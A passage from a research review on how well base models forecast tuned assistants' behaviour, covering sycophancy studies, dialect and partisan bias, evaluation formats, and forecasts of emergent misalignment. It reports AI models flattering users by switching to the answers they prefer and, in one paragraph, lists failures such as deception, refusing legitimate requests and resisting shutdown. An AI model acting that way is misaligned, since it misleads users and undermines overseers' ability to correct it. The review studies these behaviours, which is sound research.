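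*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, between models that started from the same base model and were tuned differently. It records which moral verdicts and factual claims each model gives up when a user disagrees. The best predictor of a finished model's pattern was its own earlier version after DPO. A model tuned differently from the same base was a much worse predictor, and the base model was the worst. But in five versions of Olmo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning without any SFT, the base model accounted for 0.33 to 0.94 of the pattern, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. This suggests that SFT considerably weakens the link with the base model, at least for which questions a model gives way on.

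### Differences that appear only after further training

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, testing the finished models could reveal the surviving difference. Two models can also look the same but respond differently to the next round of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and trained six copies on different text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the tokens it had already been trained on. The text for one copy was ordinary educational web pages, and for another it was harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers.

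After the same SFT, these two copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO then lowered the rate at which both refused harmful requests, by 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web pages and 24.0 for the copy trained on the safety text. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task unrelated to safety produced a similar difference.

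A tester who compared the two models after SFT would have called them equivalent. Liu and colleagues, and Huang, Chen and Dong, had found that earlier tuning can make models with the same behaviour respond differently to further tuning. Lu and colleagues found that pretraining data can have the same effect. The tester therefore could not have predicted from the models' behaviour alone what further tuning would change.

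The type of text mattered a good deal. Prose about how AI models should behave and mathematical text both gave little or no protection. The safety text also had to come last. The effect appeared in a second model family but almost vanished when the final 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion others. It may therefore be small in commercial models unless developers use far more of this text.

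### Covert bias beneath open answers

Tuning may also change how a model answers an open question about a group while leaving associations that affect less direct questions. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked for this in models' attitudes to speakers of African American English. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two accents and then judge the speakers. A language model reads a tweet in African American English, or the same message in Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is". The researchers compare how likely it is to continue with each of many personality traits:

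association = average of ln [P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

If a model gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.0012 after the first version and 0.0010 after the second, that pair contributes 0.18. The test measures covert bias because the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt bias, the researchers named a racial group in the prompt.

Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. Tuning it with three preference methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data changed the overall pattern little. One of these methods, DPO, moved the covert associations by 0.175 on average, but the shift was similar for nearly all traits (standard deviation 0.031), so the differences between traits stayed much the same. DPO moved the overt associations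 by −0.365 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.232, so the differences between traits changed much more.

Barnhart and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, whose covert pattern clearly differed from Llama's before DPO. After the same kind of DPO, each model roughly kept its own pattern. SFT before DPO made the associations more resistant to change, reducing the average covert shift in Llama from 0.175 to 0.053.

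However, covert associations weren't always so stable. When the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings, the changes varied across traits almost as much as they did for overt bias. Meta's own, far more extensive tuning also changed the covert associations. Llama 3 Instruct had the flattest curve in the matched test, but it associated nearly every trait with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues call this a new bias. It could also mean that, after reading informal dialect, the assistant is less likely to use any trait word to complete a sentence about a person.

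These associations count as expressed values, as Huang, Durmus and colleagues define the term, only if they influence an answer. They could affect the career advice an assistant gives a user who writes in African American English, or its assessment of an applicant's writing for an employer. The experiment measured the probabilities of trait words in fixed sentences and didn't test such answers. The results are a good reason to test assistants with different dialects, but they don't show how differently assistants would treat people who write in those dialects.

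### Partisan structure beneath neutral answers

What a model writes changes more when the subject is political opinion. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version the same 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version described abortion access as complex and began to summarize arguments, and it described Medicare for All neutrally. The base model's likely continuations would have been poor predictors of either answer.

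Tam also scored the models' internal activity along a direction that distinguishes Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their tweets. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores had a range of 1.75, and the Instruct version's had a range of 0.40. Five features that were active on recognisably partisan tweets were sometimes active in the base model but were at zero for every prompt in the Instruct version.

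She then added some of these features to the models' activity while they wrote. The base model called government diversity programmes "a joke" when she added a feature for attacks on President Biden, and "a moral imperative" when she added one for progressive advocacy. The Instruct version described them neutrally in both cases. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text.

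The experiment supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. The partisan score had to move equally in both models, because adding a fixed direction changes the score by the same amount in any model. Tam also found the partisan direction in the Instruct version's activity, and she cautions that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. At least part of the connection must remain, since an earlier study changed the Instruct version's stance by pushing its activity along the whole partisan direction.

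Tuning is also unlikely to have removed everything a model knows about partisan speech, because an assistant needs some of that knowledge to summarise both sides of the abortion debate. The surviving structure is therefore weak evidence that the neutral answers hide a preference. It matters more if it can affect answers in ordinary use, which Tam suggests could happen when a conversation reveals the user's politics. If so, two assistants that both give neutral answers to a stranger could still differ once a user's politics are clear, and their base models might help predict how. Tam studied only one model and its tuned version, so her results can't test either possibility.

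## How evaluations have tested base models

Tam had a base model finish sentences, then read the completions. Other researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", or to the letters labeling multiple-choice answers. An assistant will usually answer in the format the tester asks for. A base model may continue the text in some other way, but the tester can still turn the probabilities of the listed answers into a score. A value reported for a base model may therefore come from the test rather than the model.

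### Getting an answer out of a base model

The method that needs the least computation is to list the possible answers with letters or numbers and compare the probabilities of these labels. It takes one prediction per question, and the length of the answers doesn't directly affect the score. But the model has to connect each label with the opinion it stands for. Liu and colleagues tried this method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B before tuning them on survey answers. In every set of questions, each base model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, and in most sets it did so every time.

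Liu and colleagues discarded these answers. Suppose they had scored them, and the first option matched the Democratic majority on 60 of 100 questions and the Republican majority on the other 40. A model that always chose the first option would then have scored 0.60 for agreement with Democrats, which would look like a mild political leaning.

A bias towards the first option can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model's preference for an answer adds 0.5 to the answer's log-odds, while listing it first adds 3 and listing it second subtracts 3. The answer gets 97% of the probability when it comes first and 8% when it comes second. A tester who looks only at the top choice would detect only the position bias, but averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the 0.5. This assumes that the effects of position and preference add together, which may be wrong when the bias is so strong, but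 the method is easy to try.

Scoring full sentences avoids labels. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias that Liu and colleagues ran on their tuned models, consists of pairs of sentences that describe the same situation but refer to different groups. The score is how often the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability. This suits base models because it only requires them to predict text, but the groups' names can distort the result. Suppose the first group's name is five times as likely as the second's in that position, and the rest of the sentence is twice as likely after the second name. The sentence about the first group is then 2.5 times as likely overall, although the model associates the behaviour more with the second group. Scoring only the words after the name would give the opposite result.

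Bias scores of this kind are also a poor substitute for a test of opinions. Liu and colleagues found that scores on their three bias tests did not consistently change with their models' political agreement.

The remaining option is to let the model write and then judge the text. This is closest to what users see, but a base model may write something that isn't an answer, and the judge can make mistakes. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts and used another model to classify the responses. People who checked a sample accepted 31 of 35 labels for direct replies and 28 of 35 for comments added when sharing a post.

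The same study shows how much the format matters even for an assistant. The researchers asked the tuned Gemma 3 12B for its stance on 2,000 posts, using five multiple-choice questions with different wordings. For 1,460 posts, it gave the same answer to at least four of the five. Its written reply took the same stance in only 59.8% of those cases. Two annotators examined 30 of the disagreements and found few errors by the judge. More often, the stance was weak or qualified, and in some cases the model refused to take a position in the multiple-choice test but took one in writing. If an assistant's multiple-choice answers predict its own writing only roughly, a base model's answers probably won't predict that writing any better.

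### Adding examples to the prompt

Testers can use any of these methods with or without solved examples. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B models, without solved examples, whether people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear from state security measures. Two wordings with roughly the same meaning produced "no" and "yes". The base version predicted neither word. A tester could still report the probability of "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", but that total might be very small, as in the Qwen3 next-word experiment.

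Their remedy was to put a filled-in questionnaire in the prompt. They used the answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament to a voting-advice website. The model saw one politician's answers to 60 political questions and then predicted "yes" or "no" for a further statement. After repeating this for all the politicians, the researchers calculated

bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who answered "yes"

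The examples show the base model the format, and averaging over real politicians keeps any one person's views from deciding the result. The score is relative to a known population, a baseline that most tests of political opinion lack. The model predicts the answers of an explicit speaker, a Swiss politician whose other answers it has been given, so the score measures systematic error in those predictions rather than an assistant's opinion.

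Including examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem for every model. The base version of OLMo 7B answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, and its tuned version did so in 1,156. With fewer examples the base model no longer always answered "no", so the length of the prompt probably contributed. The constant "no" still produced political bias scores that varied widely between statements. The base model scored −94.5 points on the statement that digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks. It scored only −5.4 on the statement that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time, because few politicians in the comparison had agreed. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model opposed digitalisation and was nearly neutral about stay-at-home parents, even though it answered "no" to both statements.

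Similar bias scores can hide a large difference between two models when one rarely gives a confident answer. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same average absolute bias, 9.2 and 9.4 points. But the tuned model predicted individual politicians' answers correctly 83.9% of the time, and the base model only 54.5%. Always guessing the more common answer would have been correct 61.6% of the time. The base model's probabilities of "yes" mostly stayed fairly close to their average of 55%. On questions that divide politicians evenly, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% has no bias by this measure.

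On the statement about stay-at-home parents, the study's 70B base model overestimated politicians' agreement by 21 points, and the tuned model underestimated it by 26.5. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the base model's average must have been about 51% and the tuned model's about 3%. Tuning changed the prediction, but it didn't reverse a bias towards traditional families, because the base model had been close to undecided.

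### The dispute over sycophancy

The best-known disagreement about a base model's values began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's introduction that revealed which answer the user would prefer. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, chose that answer more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and natural language processing research.

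The amount of reinforcement learning made surprisingly little difference to sycophancy. Models with zero steps of RLHF, which the paper describes as pretrained language models, were about as sycophantic as those trained with RLHF. Perez and colleagues thought this was worrying but perhaps to be expected, because people who talk to each other online often share opinions.

The writer nostalgebraist found the result hard to believe because the prompt contained almost no information about the assistant, so there was no obvious reason for a well-calibrated base model to predict with confidence that the assistant would agree with the user. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and the newer davinci-002 gave the user's preferred answer an average of 53.7% and 53.5%, where 50% would mean that the user's view had no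 effect. Larger base models were not noticeably more sycophantic than small ones. The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, but the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so.

In the discussion that followed, one of the paper's authors suggested that the two analyses had reached different results because they used different measures. The paper counted how often the user's answer was the more probable one, which can exaggerate a slight preference, while nostalgebraist averaged the probability of that answer. Nostalgebraist then recalculated the results by counting and found them very similar to the earlier ones, which ruled out this explanation.

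The prompts also differed, in that Anthropic's ended with the opening of the assistant's reply, "I believe the best answer is", and nostalgebraist's did not. Adding these words raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Davinci may therefore have had a slight tendency to agree, but a much weaker one than the paper reported.

The remaining possibility was a difference between the models themselves. A commenter suggested that Anthropic's zero-step model might not have been a plain base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had begun reinforcement learning from a model trained to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Starting from such a model would have made the result much less surprising, because the model would already have learned something about how the assistant treats users. But Perez had already said, when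 asked earlier, that the paper used no such training. If he was right, the two companies' base models differed for reasons that nobody has established. Anthropic had not released its model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

A forecaster would have had ample reason to expect a sycophantic assistant from the results for Anthropic's base model, but almost none from the results for OpenAI's. Another commenter expected that a single base model could show both patterns, since people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others. Testing with a single prompt format can't resolve this problem of unknown speakers.

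### Misleading cues in base and tuned models

In a larger study from July 2026, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of open models from five families. They asked factual and reasoning questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. In one, the user says which answer they believe is right. Others include an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier turn in which the assistant chose an answer.

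The researchers gave each model every question with and without the cue and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. For the questions a model answered correctly without the cue, they counted how often the cue made it switch to the suggested answer and how often it kept the correct one. The table gives switches as a percentage of the two outcomes combined, calculated from the researchers' counts.

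| Model family | Base, all cues | Tuned, all cues | Base, user suggests an answer | Tuned, user suggests an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 47 | 0.5 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6 | 32 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 50 | 8.4 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6 | 65 | 7.2 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 24 | 25 | 13 |

Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues, which supports nostalgebraist's result. Gupta and colleagues report that these four switched answers on less than 5% as many questions as their tuned versions. That comparison exaggerates the contrast because it uses raw counts, and the base models had far fewer usable questions. Mistral's base model had 1,437, while its tuned version had 11,290. As a share of usable questions, the base model switched about an eighth as often as the tuned one, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the fiftyfold one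 in raw counts.

Some questions are missing because base models rarely produced a readable answer letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument. OLMo's base model had no usable questions of this kind. The remaining questions may have been easier, since the base model could answer them correctly in an unfamiliar format, and a model is presumably harder to mislead on easy questions. Comparing the two versions on the same questions would be fairer, but it probably wouldn't remove a gap as large as Llama's.

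Qwen2.5 is a clear exception. Its base model switched more than half the time, while its tuned model switched less than a quarter of the time. When the prompt contained an invented earlier answer from the assistant, the base model adopted it in about 95% of cases. Alibaba had used tuned Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason, but they can't test it with their comparison.

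These figures also give a rough test of whether base models keep the same ranking after tuning. Across all five families, the rank correlation between the base and tuned percentages is −0.10. Without Qwen, it is 0.80. Five models are too few for either correlation to be reliable, and each developer tuned its model differently. But the most suggestible base model was the least suggestible after tuning, so anyone using this test to choose a base model would have rejected the one that later did best.

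### Traces of the cues in base models' activity

A base model could represent a cue internally without following it. To test for this, Gupta and colleagues first found a direction in each tuned model's activity that separated the questions where the model switched its answer to follow a cue from those where it resisted. On datasets not used to find it, the direction predicted whether the model would switch, with average AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.82 across the tuned models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen switch scores higher than a randomly chosen case of resistance, so guessing gives 0.5. Subtracting the direction from a tuned model's activity restored 7% to 20% of the answers that a cue had changed, so the direction has some influence on the answer.

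Most base models switched too rarely for this method, so the researchers gave them the same prompts and tested whether their activity distinguished the questions on which the *tuned* version later switched. Some questions might be harder than others, so they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The user's suggested answer had the clearest effect, raising the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70.

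The researchers describe tuning as amplifying and reorienting a weak signal. The reorienting seems to be the larger part, since the similarity between the base and tuned directions averaged 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A tester who found the base model's direction would therefore have learned very little about the tuned model's direction.

OLMo 2's developers released the model's intermediate training stages, so Gupta and colleagues could see when the behaviour appeared. When given a cue, the base model switched its answer on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without one, and this rose to 57.7% after SFT. By then the direction was already similar to the final model's (0.83). The main change came before preference tuning, so raters' liking for agreement can't fully explain it unless the SFT examples came from assistants that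 raters had already influenced. At least in this model, a test would have given almost no warning before SFT but a good one after it.

These results all come from single-letter answers given without reasoning. In a pilot with reasoning, the researchers found a much weaker direction that was largely unrelated to the first. The results also don't show that base models are independent-minded, since a model that ignored all suggestions would resist bad ones but also miss good ones.

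### Tuning and neutral answers

Osman and colleagues also compared base and tuned models in their November 2026 study of politicians' posts. Their collection contains 4,600 posts from about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from governing parties and half from the opposition. For each post, the model identified the position the post expressed and chose whether to support it, oppose it, stay neutral or answer that it was unsure. Tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen2.5 14B.

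This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' findings from tuning models on WildChat, and with Tam's comparison of Llama's two versions. A forecast of any assistant's stance on a political post should allow for a move towards neutrality, whatever the base model's likelihoods.

After excluding neutral and unsure answers, the researchers found that Gemma's "agreement" was 67.8% before tuning and 68.2% after. Agreement here measures how consistently a model answered the five wordings of a question, so the similar scores don't show that the assistant kept the base model's opinions. A model that consistently supported a post before tuning and consistently opposed it afterwards would have the same agreement both times.

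| Model | Agreement, all answers: base | Tuned | Agreement, support and oppose only: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 54.2 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

The result shows that much of Gemma's apparent loss of consistency came from switching between neutrality and a stance, not between support and opposition. Testing whether base models predict assistants' political stances would require comparing the base model's and the assistant's answers to each post. The researchers gave both versions the same posts, so the data must exist, but they report only the totals.

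Even a good match might only reflect a general tendency to agree, since two models with that tendency would match on nearly every post without sharing any political view. One of the tuned models in the study, DictaLM 2.0, never expressed opposition to any political group in the five countries that the researchers report in detail. Correct predictions should therefore count only if the forecaster is more accurate than a simple rule such as "always support".

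### Forecasts made before tuning

Few studies have compared measurements made before tuning with the results afterwards. Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment comes closest to a direct test for base models. Its base model results predicted the broad ranking of the assistants but not the ranking among the better ones. Two other projects from 2026 study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

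Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied which questions bring out misbehaviour. They further trained tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on material such as risky financial advice. A judge model scored how harmless the misaligned models' and the original pretrained model's answers to each question were. If pretraining determines where misbehaviour appears, the misaligned and pretrained models should score badly on the same questions.

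The two sets of scores were weakly correlated. The correlation averaged 0.30 on 1,414 ordinary user questions and also on 320 questions about harmful subjects, which means that one set of scores accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The average was similar on a smaller set of 24 questions, but none of the 16 misaligned models had a statistically significant correlation there. The link could be weaker in model families other than Qwen2.5, which was the exception among Gupta and colleagues' base models and whose pretraining data had already passed through an assistant.

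Internal activity was a better predictor. Zhang and colleagues recorded each model's activity as it read a question, before the narrow training, and fitted a formula to predict how harmless the answers would be after that training. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness, whether the activity came from the pretrained model or the tuned one. But fitting the formula required scores from a model that had already gone through the narrow training. The formula can therefore predict how harmless that model's answers to new questions will be, but not the results of a training run that hasn't happened.

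In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues set out to forecast the results of new training runs. They built more than 5,000 questions from combinations of 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether training that model on that dataset will increase the rate of that failure more than harmless training would. The paper uses "base model" to mean the model before this training, including finished assistants such as GPT-4.1, so the forecasts concern what further tuning changes in an already tuned model.

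Chen and colleagues measured each failure by sampling 20 answers to each of 200 multiple-choice questions, which had one misaligned answer each. They tested the forecasts on 426 combinations that involved the five most capable models and datasets the forecaster hadn't seen. The failure became more common in 95 of them, or 22%. Always predicting "no" would be right 78% of the time, so the researchers also used AUROC, on which such a forecast scores 0.5. The table shows how the results depended on what the forecaster knew.

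| Information available before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's own rate of misaligned answers | 0.410 |
| How often this failure had emerged in other runs | 0.713 |
| Both | 0.736 |
| Both, plus scores from an AI that read the training data | 0.797 |

The final version, fitted on slightly more data, reached an AUROC of 0.801. On a test set balanced so that half the answers were "yes", it was right 69.7% of the time. Leading language models that only read a description and a sample of the data did much worse, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. When the researchers asked each model to predict how training would affect it, the AUROC was 0.448.

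The first row is the most relevant to forecasting from a model's earlier behaviour. A model's starting rate alone was a worse predictor than a coin toss. Chen and colleagues attribute a similar pattern in their training data mainly to the fact that they were predicting the increase over the starting rate. If one model goes from 10% misaligned answers to 12%, and another from 1% to 9%, the starting rates correctly predict which model will be worse after training, but not which will change more. The study scored only predictions of the change, so its result doesn't show that earlier behaviour is useless for predicting later behaviour.

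Reading the training data helped most in predicting which dataset would cause a particular failure. The failure's past frequency is the same for every dataset, so it has an AUROC of 0.5 on this comparison, while the complete forecaster scored 0.792. When the dataset was fixed and the forecaster had to rank models and failures, reading the data added nothing to the other information. The researchers say their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. This fits the view that tuning sets the values, at least for training on deliberately bad examples.

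The forecasts also share a weakness of multiple-choice tests, since they can correctly predict which answers a model will choose but offer little information about how it will treat a user. Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and trained four models on what was left. All four gave fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers than models trained on the whole collection, although most of the differences were tiny. They then had an AI auditor hold conversations of up to 30 turns with the GPT-4.1 versions. Training on the filtered data raised the score on a ten-point scale of concerning behaviour by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for training on all the data, a difference well within the margin of error.

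### What developers publish about base models

The companies behind the leading assistants have the base models and could easily test them. Anthropic has published some results of this kind, including two in research papers about particular questions. Perez and colleagues' zero-step models already showed the later behaviour, but the base model in Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment showed no sign of the later behaviour studied there.

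Outside researchers can test only the models that developers make available. nostalgebraist could examine davinci because OpenAI offered access to it. Haller and colleagues tested only the tuned version of the largest Llama 3.1 model because no hosting service offered the base version in a form they could use. Chen and colleagues could train GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, but they had to start from the version already tuned as an assistant.

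Developers' safety documents also describe problems in terms that suit assistants. Chen and colleagues drew on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's safety tests, and on an Anthropic risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The failures they took from these include refusing legitimate requests, encouraging emotional dependence and resisting shutdown. A base model can refuse a request only if the prompt sets up someone who could refuse it, and its refusal rate can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, as Pythia 12B's did.

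Readers could do little with a base model's refusal rate in a system card unless the card also gave the prompt, the scoring rule and the share of outputs that contained no answer. A result from the same test after SFT would be at least as useful as these details, because OLMo 2 began to follow misleading cues at that stage.
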